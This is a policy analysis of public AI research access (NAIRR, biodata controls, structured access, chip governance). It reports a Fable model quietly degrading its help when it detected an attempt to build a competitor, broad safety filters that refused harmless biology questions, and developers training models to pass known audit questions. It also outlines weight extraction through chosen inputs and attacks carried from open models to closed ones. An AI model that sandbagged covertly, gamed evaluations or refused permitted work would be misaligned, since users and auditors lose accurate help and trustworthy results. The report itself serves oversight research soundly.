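The number ε sets the strength of the protection. With ε = 0.1, including a patient's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%, so the finished model reveals very little about whether her record was used. A smaller ε requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

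This protects individuals, which is the purpose of the census laws, but it doesn't keep a dangerous capability from spreading. A statistical agency wants general patterns to leave the enclave and individual facts to stay inside. When a model is trained on hazardous biological data, the general patterns are the hazard, and a method that hides each record while preserving those patterns would release them.

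A model is also easier to put to new uses than a table. The economist's coefficients are useful for understanding AI and hiring, and not much else, but someone who downloads an adapted medical model can train it further for a purpose no reviewer considered. A provider can prevent this by keeping the model in the enclave and letting people query it, but it must then check queries for as long as the service runs. NAIRR's duty to publish favours releasing the model instead.

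A company can't run its own census, because it has no legal power to make every firm answer. The bureau's enclave therefore keeps its value for as long as the records matter, and it can protect a record for a lifetime. Access controls on a capable AI model may delay the spread of its capabilities by only months or years, because another developer can often build something similar from public data and rented computing. If that developer releases the weights, restrictions on the first model protect very little.

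### Grading biological data by risk

These differences suggest restricting access to the training data, at least where the data are rare and expensive to produce. Researchers have developed this idea furthest in biology. In February 2026, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues reported in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* that more than 100 researchers had endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of AI models trained on biological data. The call followed a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists had agreed on precautions for early genetic engineering.

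*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, named after the biosafety levels that set precautions for laboratories. A dataset's level would depend on how much it could add to a model's dangerous capabilities, and each level would add controls to those below it. Data at the lowest level would stay open, while the most sensitive data would be kept in controlled settings much like the locked rooms where economists use confidential federal data.

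Most biology would carry on as before. Supporters expect the controls to cover about 1% of biological data, according to *Bioinfohazards*, The Cognitive Revolution's page for an interview with Jassi Pannu, who worked on both papers. The page also gives the main evidence that the controls could work. The teams behind Evo and ESM, two families of biological AI models, left certain data out of training, such as the DNA of viruses that infect humans. The models became much worse at dangerous tasks but kept their useful abilities elsewhere.

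That result is encouraging, but it shows only what happens when a developer chooses to leave data out. Someone else with the data could train the same model further and perhaps restore some of what is missing. The controls would therefore help most with unreleased data, since they can't recall files that laboratories around the world have already downloaded.

A year earlier, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) had raised a more basic objection. It argued that nobody can tell in advance which data points to withhold so that a model can't make dangerous predictions but can still make related useful ones. Data that help a model predict whether a virus will become more harmful may also help it predict whether a virus used to deliver a vaccine is safe. The report argued that the main option is to exclude large amounts of data.

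The Evo and ESM results don't really contradict this, because those teams excluded whole categories. One per cent of all biological data can still be a large share of what a virologist uses. So the proposal could hinder vaccine research a good deal while barely affecting biology as a whole, and the average figure wouldn't show the harm to vaccine research.

The delay could hurt most in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay by a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal, examines how the levels would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. At the data centres' pace, a researcher who applied in January 2020 would have started work in about July, but the first US vaccine trial began in March. An agency could avoid most of that wait by clearing researchers before an outbreak and writing down in advance who may lower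 a dataset's level and how fast. It would need enough staff to do this, and the pauses of 2025 suggest it might not have them.

Other proposals differ in what they would control or which problem they address. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes grading AI tools and verifying their users. This could cover a tool whose training data are already public, provided the developer hasn't released the weights. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) argues that American biological data are too scattered and incompatible, and proposes managed access partly to get more use out of them. The same argument applies to statistical agencies' enclaves, which let researchers use records that would otherwise be unavailable.

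The Genesis Mission could be an early test of the proposal. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) contrasted the proposal with the mission's aim of training AI quickly on huge scientific datasets. The Department of Energy can accommodate both if it grades its biological data before connecting them to the platform, and the executive order's vetting requirement gives it grounds to do so. The government could attach the same condition to new data that it pays for, but it has much less control over data that companies and foreign laboratories produce with their own money.

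## The case for wide public access, and the charge that it helps the largest firms

Companies own most of the computing that advanced AI needs, and many keep the weights of their strongest models private. Supporters of wide public access want the government to give researchers another way to get access to advanced AI. Some of NAIRR's fiercest critics also want control over AI to be more widely shared, but they argue that the programme makes researchers more dependent on the companies that already dominate the field.

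### Why supporters want public provision

Supporters often speak of an "access divide", a phrase from the plan for NAIRR, the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023). It means the gap between researchers at rich companies and universities and everyone else. Their argument has four steps:

1. A few organisations hold the computing and data that much AI research requires.
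2. Those organisations can therefore decide which questions get studied. Other researchers pick topics that fit the machines they have.
3. Universities lose the ability to check what companies claim about their models and to train the people who would build the next ones. The Task Force described a "brain drain" of top researchers to a small set of companies.
4. If the government provides computing, data and models, more people can choose their own questions and test the companies' answers.

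The second step is well supported. Gil and Jha (2024) reported in *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* that academics steer their research towards what their resources allow. Some professors spend a day a week or more working in industry, where they can use much larger machines but often can't publish their work.

The fourth step works for at least some people. GovTech described Hongbo Zhang, a robotics researcher at Middle Tennessee State University who is developing humanoid robots for farms. His project needed more computing power than his campus had, and NAIRR gave him time at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center.

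The Task Force also hoped that public computing would bring more women and minorities into AI, but this part of the case is weaker. Its own figures show that women earned about 20% of North American doctorates in AI in 2020, about the same share as in computer science as a whole. If a shortage of computing kept women out of AI in particular, their share would probably be lower in AI.

Supporters of wide public access don't all need the same result. Among the CREATE AI Act's sponsors, Senator Booker's aim depends on who controls the resources, while Senator Young's could be met even if every researcher used a large company's cloud.

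### Academia's shrinking share of large models

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known measurement of the divide. It uses a dataset of about 650 notable models and covers the years up to 2022. A model counts as large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter for models of its time. Academic laboratories made about 65% of these large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up only of industry researchers accounted for about 81%.

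Counting models as "notable" because they were widely used could easily have exaggerated the trend, since companies have millions of customers. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore left out models that were notable only for their use, and kept those that were highly cited, historically important or the best of their time at some task.

Other evidence in the study supports this. Of 23 models with more than a billion weights released in 2022, 16 came from industry alone and one from academia alone. In papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, groups with industry members reported hardware five times as powerful as that of other groups.

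These are shares, so they don't show that universities did less AI research than before. Companies may have done much more. Money also explains only part of the gap. Large training runs need specialist engineers, whom universities rarely employ, and many academics prefer questions that need little computing. Free GPU time wouldn't change those preferences, and it would do little about the shortage of engineers unless it came with staff.

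Academics adapted partly by studying models that companies gave away. Google released BERT, a language model, in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers about it and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. These researchers could do useful work without training a large model themselves, but a company had chosen which model they would all study.

The study's argument about scrutiny depends on universities being more open than companies. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models and estimated that an all-academic team had about an 81% chance of publishing its code, compared with roughly 49% for an all-industry team. The sample is small and the estimate uncertain, though the difference is statistically significant. Academics can also criticise a company's product without the risk of being fired by that company.

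Besiroglu and colleagues recommended that governments provide computing for work that companies are likely to neglect, such as safety research, close study of large models, and models for neglected diseases, rather than for everyone. The NAIRR pilot's reviewers don't have to consider whether a company would have done the work anyway. Besiroglu and colleagues also wanted companies to give outside researchers structured access to their models, and suggested that NAIRR could write a standard procedure for it.

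The figures end before the NAIRR pilot began in 2024, so they explain why people wanted it but can't show whether it helped.

### What publicly owned AI would mean

A government can provide AI by paying for credits on a company's cloud, without owning any of it. It can also buy computers and let a university run them, as NSF has done for decades. Advocates of publicly owned AI would go further and have public institutions train their own models, so that researchers don't have to rely on a company to release one.

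Writing in The Hill, people at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which led the call for NAIRR, proposed federal credits for commercial clouds in the short term while the government built a public cloud for the long term. They were answering critics who feared that the plan would strengthen large technology companies, as well as free-market critics who thought the government should just buy credits and build nothing.

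The objection to building is that AI hardware ages quickly. In 2021 John Etchemendy, a director of the same Stanford institute, warned that a new supercomputer centre would be obsolete within a few years. To address this, the Task Force proposed investing $750 million in new resources every two years, with each set lasting six years, but Congress never funded the plan.

Public bodies in Europe have even trained models. BigScience, a collaboration with support from the French public computing organisation GENCI, released the open language model BLOOM in 2022. In 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion weights. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, the same amount as in the background section's example of a training run. A public institution can therefore build a large model, but keeping one close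 to the frontier would mean paying for ever larger runs, probably every year or so.

### AI Now's charge

AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research organisations that study the social effects of technology, asked the Task Force to recommend against shared computing altogether. They accepted that a few companies had too much control over AI research, but they expected NAIRR to rent its infrastructure from those companies and saw no realistic alternative in the short or medium term.

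Renting computing power would send public money to cloud companies, and critics argued that it would do other harm too. Cloud companies also supply the tools and working environments that shape how people do AI research, and researchers who learn those tools are likely to keep using them. A government that depends on a few suppliers may find it harder to regulate them, especially if it also believes it needs them to beat China. Companies can also take models that academics trained with public help and turn them into products without disclosing how.

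The AI Now Institute and Data & Society also argued that a programme built around computing treats the kind of AI that needs the most computing power as the most advanced, and neglects the lawyers, historians and community groups who study how AI affects people. They wanted the money to go to scholarships, fellowships for social researchers in federal agencies, and public forums where affected communities could help decide how AI is used. They also wanted NSF to stop funding research institutes jointly with companies.

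Meredith Whittaker, who signed the response, likened technology companies' hold on academic AI to the US military's earlier influence over science in a separate paper, according to Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*. The comparison suggests that a funder can shape a field without dictating any result, because researchers learn which subjects attract resources.

After the pilot began, Sarah Myers West, another signatory and by then co-executive director of AI Now, was still sceptical of its goals in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024). In its introduction, Marketplace mentioned critics' warning that the plan amounted to investing taxpayers' money in Big Tech.

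### How the charge fits NAIRR

In the pilot, companies have mostly given resources to the government instead of selling them. NSF lists pledges worth about $57 million, including $30 million from Nvidia and $20 million from Microsoft. The total excludes pledges without a dollar value, such as those from Amazon and Google. These are small sums for such companies, so the charge that the pilot helps them makes more sense if it is about habits and influence than if it is about revenue.

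Some donors also choose the subject of the research they support. Anthropic offered its Claude model to ten researchers working on climate change. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, testing and the effects of AI on society. The choice still belongs to the company, although a company that wanted to avoid criticism would be unlikely to pick those subjects.

The pilot gives some evidence of dependence on private companies. Slides from January 2026 by Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "On Pause", with no reason given. The companies may have already delivered what they promised. Either way, researchers could no longer apply for three of the best-known private resources, and NSF could not make the companies provide more.

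The pause didn't stop the programme, partly because AI Now's prediction about renting was too pessimistic. The same slides list five federally funded systems with a combined 1,360 H100 or Grace Hopper chips. Running without a break, these chips would supply nearly 12 million GPU hours a year, though NAIRR has to share them with other scientists. NSF announced a gift of one million H100 hours from Voltage Park, a smaller cloud company, which is about what the five systems could supply in a month.

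Nvidia's offer was harder to replace. It had earmarked $24 million of its pledge for computing on its DGX Cloud. At $3 per GPU hour, that would buy 8 million GPU hours, though the real number was probably lower because DGX Cloud was a premium service. Nvidia says that each research group had at least four machines to itself for at least a month. With eight GPUs in each machine, each group had at least about 23,000 GPU hours.

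Researchers usually have to wait in a queue to use public supercomputers. According to Gil and Jha, AI researchers consider queues unreliable when a conference deadline is near, and many would rather own a smaller machine that is always available. Public machines can therefore replace much of the computing time that researchers would get from their own machines, but not the convenience.

Some evidence also supports the claim about proprietary tools. NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center a grant to help NAIRR researchers use Nvidia's DGX Cloud, as UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research* reported. Nvidia donated the computing, but the public paid for staff to make the company's platform easier to use. It is less clear how much this ties researchers to Nvidia's cloud, since most AI software is open source and runs on any large cloud. Researchers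 are more strongly tied to Nvidia's chips, because those who use public machines also work mostly with its GPUs and software.

### The Genesis Mission

The charge fits the Genesis Mission better. In October 2026, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. Nvidia pledged $1 billion (42% of the total), AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. Amazon's cloud division pledged up to $50 million in credits, which federal agencies and their research partners will apply to existing contracts.

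The $2.4 billion presumably overlaps a great deal with the $2.5 billion in partners' contributions that, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, Darío Gil cited in November. Adding the two figures would probably count much of the money twice.

Companies take part in the research as well as supplying it. Large teams needed a company partner to apply for the Department of Energy's $293 million funding call. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* reported that more companies than universities, national laboratories or non-profits took part in the first 278 awards. This is a count of participants, not of money received, and many of the companies may be small. Teams usually own their inventions, and the government gets the right to use them.

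Federal agencies have committed about twice as much as the companies, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). Funding alone doesn't determine who depends on whom, because an agency can pay for most of a project and still be unable to run it without a company's chips or models.

Genesis also has a different aim from NAIRR. Gil wants to double the productivity of American research within a decade. If large companies help him do that, Genesis will have met its goal, even if they gain more power over AI. AI Now's criticism would then be a reason not to present Genesis as a way of democratising AI, and perhaps to attach conditions to the partnerships.

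### How far the replies meet the charge

Defenders of public access can point to three things that don't fit AI Now's picture.

Publicly owned machines answer the charge about cloud companies fairly well, because a company can't withdraw a supercomputer that a university already runs, and the university decides who may use it and on what terms. But they do little to reduce dependence on chip companies. All five of the newer GPU systems use Nvidia chips, so each expansion also means buying from Nvidia. San Diego's Voyager, with 336 Intel chips, and the test machines at Argonne give researchers some experience with alternatives, but on a much smaller scale.

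NSF's award to Ai2 for fully open models addresses academics' dependence on companies' models. Nobody can pause a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If a public model became as popular with academics as BERT was, a company would no longer be choosing what they study. But Nvidia is providing about half of the support. Ai2 will also need new money for each generation of models, and it is unclear who will pay.

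NSF plans to fund up to ten regional hubs from its $100 million programme, so each might get around $10 million for coordination and training. Each hub's partners supply the computing, so the effect on dependence on the largest firms will vary. A hub that runs a cluster bought by its state would answer AI Now's critique well, while one that hands out credits from a cloud company would have the same weakness as the paused NAIRR offers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the partners could reach a scale that "no federal program" could achieve alone, which is much the same premise as that of AI Now's critique.

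None of these replies addresses AI Now's objection to the purpose of the programme. The best answer to that objection is Besiroglu and colleagues' argument about scrutiny. Holding AI companies to account requires people outside the companies who can examine a large model in detail, and they need computing power to do it. How much computing power helps depends on the harm, though. To find out whether a hiring system discriminates, an investigator may need a legal right to the employer's records far more than she needs GPUs. The two sides could agree to fund both kinds of research, but in 2021 AI Now thought that money spent on computing would not be available for the second kind.

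### What each side should expect to see

The number of NAIRR projects rose from over 700 in June 2026 to over 800 in September. Both sides would expect growth when a programme offers free computing, so the increase doesn't show which is right.

| What to look at | If public access spreads control | If it deepens dependence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where projects run | A growing share of GPU hours on public machines | A growing share on company clouds and model services |
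| What happens when free credits end | Researchers move their work elsewhere at little cost | They become paying customers of the same company, or give up the project |
| Subjects of research | More independent tests of companies' claims, including unwelcome ones | More work on subjects for which companies offer credits |
| Models that researchers build on | More models with public data and code | Mostly models that companies chose to release |
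| Careers | More AI researchers stay at universities | Researchers train on public allocations, then leave for the suppliers |

The results could be mixed. If NSF buys more machines like its current ones, researchers might well become less dependent on cloud companies but more dependent on Nvidia. The last row is hard to interpret because companies would attract researchers with high pay whether or not NAIRR existed.

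The second row is the easiest to check because the three cloud offers were paused. Someone could use the pilot's public list of projects to find the groups that used DGX Cloud, Amazon or Google, and ask them where they ran their next experiments and who paid.

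## The case for access on conditions set by risk

Supporters of conditional access would let many people use, study and adapt advanced models, but limit how many can build or alter one without oversight. They think outside testing makes AI safer and giving more people dangerous capabilities makes it less safe, so they believe a public programme should support testing without spreading those capabilities.

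### A model service inside NAIRR

In 2022, while the Task Force was still designing NAIRR, *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* argued that researchers would need more than computing and data. Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane wrote it for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit in Oxford. They predicted that developers would become less willing to let others download their best models, because keeping the weights lets them charge for access and watch for misuse. Universities would then be unable to study the most important systems, even if they had plenty of chips.

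They also argued that studying an existing model costs far less than training one. PaLM, a leading Google model at the time, cost an estimated $9 million to $17 million to train. A study of anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3 probably took 10,000 prompts and 10,000 answers of about 20 tokens each. Those 400,000 tokens cost $24 at OpenAI's price. They calculated that even at $100 a study, one large training run would cost as much as having every AI doctoral student in the country run five such studies.

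They wanted NAIRR to do three things:

- run a platform where researchers could question, fine-tune and inspect large models without downloading them
- let researchers spend their computing allocations on models that other organisations host
- find ways to persuade companies, universities and agencies to offer their models through the platform

Researchers would have easy access to most models but would have to apply to use those with high potential for misuse. NAIRR could limit what researchers asked of those models or how they altered them, and would monitor the service for suspicious activity, such as someone generating large amounts of political text. It would also host models that academics had trained on its computers, so that they could share their work without putting the weights online.

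Anderljung and colleagues expected companies to be the hardest to recruit. They suggested paying companies, protecting their trade secrets with strong security, and starting with academics' models to show that the platform worked.

NAIRR's model credits and the National Deep Inference Fabric now cover parts of this plan, but there is no common platform with levels of access set by risk.

### Review that grows with the request

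Two of the three also proposed conditions on computing time. In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) told the Task Force that its plans protected sensitive data but did too little about the models people would build. They wanted stricter requirements for larger allocations of computing time.

A team with a small allocation would describe its plans and sign a code of conduct, and NAIRR would make spot checks. A team with a very large one would go through a longer review, follow the federal risk-management framework for AI and accept policies on how it could publish and use the model. NAIRR might also require an outside audit, or have the team give a few dozen researchers early access and pay them for any flaws they found.

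Heim and Anderljung chose compute as the measure because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because there is no agreed way to measure data quality. A project's stated purpose is by itself a poor guide to its risk, since an AI tool for discovering drugs can also design toxic substances.

They suggested setting the thresholds as a fraction of the compute used in a leading system's final training run, with different thresholds for different fields, since protein-folding models, for instance, need much less compute than language models. As an illustration, if the threshold were 1% of the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP run in the background section, it would be 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 44,000 hours on an H100. Leading models now use far more compute than that run. The Ohio researcher's 20 runs total 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1.5% of the threshold, so she would sign the code of conduct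 and start work. A group running four of Nvidia's eight-GPU machines for a month would use about half the threshold amount.

This measure counts only the compute a project itself uses, so a team that adapts a strong open-weight model with hazardous biological data could stay well below the threshold. Heim and Anderljung's suggestion of stricter rules for high-risk fields would help, but reviewers would also need to ask which model a team starts from and what data it adds.

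A team that fails the review could also rent chips commercially. To address this, *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, by Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, proposed both similar tiers for public computing in Britain and a duty on all compute providers to check who their customers are. They also wanted companies to report very large training runs.

### What structured access involves

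In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) defines the term as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. The controls have to stop the user from doing harm with the system, on purpose or by accident, and from getting round the controls by altering the system or making her own version.

He calls limits on what people do with a system "use controls". Some are built into the software, such as a model's refusal of certain requests, and others are procedures, such as vetting applicants. Modification and reproduction controls protect the use controls. For example, a developer can keep the weights on its own servers. It can also cap the number of questions each user may ask, because someone with enough of the model's answers could train a copy on them.

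Shevlane doubts that developers can get the same protection by publishing a model with something left out. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, by releasing it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online had the whole chatbot, and the rest couldn't get any text from it. A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw a function that turns out to be dangerous.

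### From questions to full weights

Structured access can include much more than a chat window. The order in this table is approximate, since a provider could allow inspection but forbid fine-tuning.

| Access | Research it permits | Control the provider loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions and answers | Tests of accuracy, bias and refusals; trial-and-error searches for questions that make the model misbehave | Little, because the provider can log, filter and cap requests. Users may still collect answers to train a rival model |
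| Fine-tuning (further training) through the service | Adapting the model to a field; checking whether a little training brings back harmful abilities | Much of the model's own tendency to refuse. The provider can still screen the training data and delete the altered model |
| Inspection of internals through the service | Tracing how the model reaches an answer; using its internal numbers to find weaknesses | Some secrecy about the design, which could help someone rebuild part of the model |
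| Full weights | Any of these studies by any method, on the researcher's own machines | All technical control. The provider can rely only on contracts and the law, and can't be sure of getting every copy back |

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than a model's answers to their questions. A finite number of questions can reveal failures but can't rule them out. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. She can ask thousands of questions, find no flattery and still have missed it. If she can read the model's internal numbers, she can test whether they differ between users who say they are conservative and those who say they are liberal. If she can't tell the two groups apart from the numbers, she has much better evidence that the model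 doesn't adapt its answers to users' politics.

Shallow access can also mislead an evaluator, who can't tell whether the model is safe or a separate filter is catching its bad answers. A developer that knows the evaluator's questions can train the model to answer them safely without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the internals of open models, then tried them on the closed ones. This supports deeper access, but it also shows how open weights can help an attacker.

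*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends question-and-answer access as the minimum for an informative audit. This access gives direct evidence of how a particular system behaves, works with any design and carries less risk than deeper access. Casper and colleagues could accept all of these points, but they object to limiting audits to this access. An investigator who suspects that a hiring tool scores women lower than men can learn a lot from queries alone. If she suspects that a model has a dangerous ability it normally doesn't show, she should try fine-tuning it. In either case, the developer's documents, such as records of the training data and internal test results, would also help her.

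Deeper access could let users reconstruct a model's weights even if the service never hands them over. Much of a language model's computation is multiplying a list of numbers, x, by a table of weights, W, to get a new list, y = Wx. If x is all zeros except for a single 1, then y is one column of W. A user who could choose x and read y would therefore recover all 67 million weights in a table of 8,192 rows and columns in 8,192 steps.

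Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors develop their tests on a mock version of the model, then having the developer run those tests on the real one. For the deepest access, auditors could work on the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. The National Deep Inference Fabric shows that remote inspection is technically feasible, though it hasn't had to protect weights from theft.

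### How companies apply the idea in 2026

Anthropic offers one model with two sets of safeguards. In April 2026 it gave an early version, Mythos Preview, to about 150 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Jacobs's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*, they reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. On 9 June the company released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. If a Fable user asks about certain subjects, such as cybersecurity, an older model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happens in under 5% of sessions on average, and the safeguards will catch some harmless requests. Anthropic lifts some of these safeguards for Mythos users.

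In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. He still thought Fable was worth having, because without the safeguards the public would have had only the older model. In September, Anthropic kept the two-version design for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1* reported 85% fewer false alarms on harmless medical questions. Organisations get Mythos 5.1 through one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for life sciences, which Anthropic developed with the US government.

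OpenAI runs a security programme called Daybreak. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, partners in the Blue tier get general models for defensive tasks, while those in the Red tier get models that are less likely to refuse risky tasks, such as writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that in September OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to vetted Daybreak participants. OpenAI kept Astra's strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers. In November it added GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within limits the researcher sets. Security teams apply for it through Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

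In these programmes, vetting changes what a model will do for a customer but does not give her more access to its internals. A hospital's security team with Mythos gets better help than a Fable user, but both can only ask questions and read answers. The programmes can therefore be very useful to defenders while doing little for the auditors Casper and colleagues have in mind.

Anthropic also made Fable 5 less useful, without telling the user, when its software detected an attempt to build a competing frontier model, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. This restriction fits the aim of not adding more unchecked AI developers, but it also protects Anthropic from competition. An academic who studies how large models learn could trigger it by mistake, get worse help and draw the wrong conclusions from it. A visible refusal would at least let her look for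 another model or ask for an exception.

### Companies and public bodies as gatekeepers

A company can write its own criteria for access and change them when it likes, while the Census Bureau has to follow the law and its published criteria. A researcher the Bureau refuses has a legal right to appeal, but an applicant refused by a company generally does not, even if the company offers to reconsider.

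Independence is harder to judge. A company that controls access to its own model has sales to protect, and researchers may be looking for faults in it. A public agency has no sales to protect, but politicians can change its priorities or cut its staff, as the suspended data applications of 2025 showed.

Companies usually grant access faster than federal programmes do. Anthropic first limited Mythos to a handful of organisations, then released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A researcher can easily wait twice as long for one confidential dataset. But Anthropic had a commercial reason to hurry, so its speed isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement.

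The government can move quickly too. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off both new models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. The order took effect at once, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everybody. The department lifted the order on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

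Anthropic didn't object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases. It wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to a statement in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Census Bureau's example supports its point. Researchers can predict the bureau's decisions fairly well because it follows a fixed procedure, whereas an agency that acts without one can be as unpredictable as any company.

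A NAIRR model service might have handled the June order better. NAIRR could have asked every team member for their citizenship, as some federal facilities already do, and suspended access only for foreign researchers. This would still have disrupted many university laboratories.

The two kinds of gatekeeper could also share the work. Shevlane suggests a central repository where many developers place their models and experts make consistent decisions about who gets which functions. A company could keep its weights on its own servers and watch for misuse, while a public or independent body set the access criteria and heard appeals. The company would give up some control over its product, so it would probably want payment or a legal duty that also applied to its competitors.

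### Favoured institutions and excluded critics

Critics can fairly say that conditional access has so far favoured the well connected. Apple and Nvidia were among the early Mythos partners, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, and Daybreak's expansion in August brought in IBM, Cisco and Accenture. Some of this makes sense, because a flaw in Apple's software can affect a huge number of people and it is better for Apple to find it before an attacker does. But that reasoning doesn't apply to research, where a small college may have the best idea for a test. Besiroglu and colleagues worry that structured access could entrench existing inequalities among researchers.

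Independent review would help if reviewers judged the project and the person rather than the institution's fame. Low-risk access should need little or no review, as Anderljung and colleagues proposed, because long forms favour universities with staff to fill them in. Hosting the model centrally also helps, because a small college doesn't need its own secure computer room if the weights never leave the provider's servers.

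Protecting a provider's critics is harder. A company could refuse or delay their applications, or close their accounts after an embarrassing result. It might not need to invent a reason, because a safety tester often has to try to get harmful answers, which the terms of use may well forbid, and her requests can look just like an attacker's.

Legal protection for good-faith research would solve part of this problem. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. But a company can still sue a researcher or end her access, and the policy may not help someone who tests a model for political bias. A law could go further and forbid retaliation against researchers who avoid causing harm, protect any private data they find and report dangerous flaws before publishing. The provider would still need to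 be able to suspend a suspicious account at once, but an independent reviewer could then decide within days whether to restore it.

Shevlane considers a broader objection, that structured access centralises power in developers. He replies that publishing a model's weights lets everyone use it without giving them a say in the rules for its use. The benefits may also go to people who are already powerful. Widely available handcuffs, for example, mostly help the police, who have legal authority to arrest people. Likewise, an employee can't put her boss under AI surveillance just because the software is free.

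That is a good reason not to equate open release with democracy, but it is less convincing for research. An academic with the weights can check a company's claims without asking permission, and structured access removes that independence unless somebody guarantees it. Shevlane responds that governments could require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access. NAIRR could start smaller by asking for such terms when it accepts model credits from OpenAI or Anthropic. The companies might refuse because they are giving the credits away, so NAIRR would have more leverage if it could pay for them.

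## The case for limiting who can obtain large-scale computing

Anthropic and OpenAI can vet the users of their strongest models, but this contains those models' capabilities only as long as nobody else can copy the models or build equal ones. Supporters of limits on compute want the government to act earlier, by controlling who can gather large numbers of AI chips. They argue that this can slow the spread of dangerous capabilities even to people who would never submit to vetting.

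### Why chips, and not data or code

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the argument in detail. Their starting point is that people can copy data, code and trained models at almost no cost, while a chip is a physical object. They think four features make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI:

- It is detectable. Large training runs need thousands of chips in one place, and the chips draw a lot of power. A cluster of 100,000 H100s uses about 70 megawatts before cooling, enough for more than 50,000 American homes.
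- It is excludable. A seller can refuse to hand over a chip.
- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and add up their performance, but they have no comparable unit for good data or clever code.
- Few firms supply it. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

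Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang go further in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), proposing that states guard advanced AI chips much as they guard the material for nuclear weapons, by tracking the chips and stopping smugglers. These controls are aimed mainly at terrorists and rogue states, who might use AI to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Against rival great powers, the plan relies more on the threat of sabotage. It also calls for developers to protect model weights from theft.

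The nuclear comparison is imperfect because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, whereas the amount of uranium in a bomb depends on physics and doesn't fall much over time. If better methods cut the compute requirement to a third each year, then after two years 1,000 chips could do what had previously taken 9,000. Sastry and colleagues accept this and recommend that governments revisit their limits regularly. They also accept that some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little compute, so chip controls can't be the only safeguard.

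### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues describe three ways a government could use compute to govern AI. One is to find out who is developing what, which they call visibility. A government could require cloud companies and developers to report large training runs, or help to keep an international register of AI chips. It could also check what kind of work a data centre is doing without exposing customers' data.

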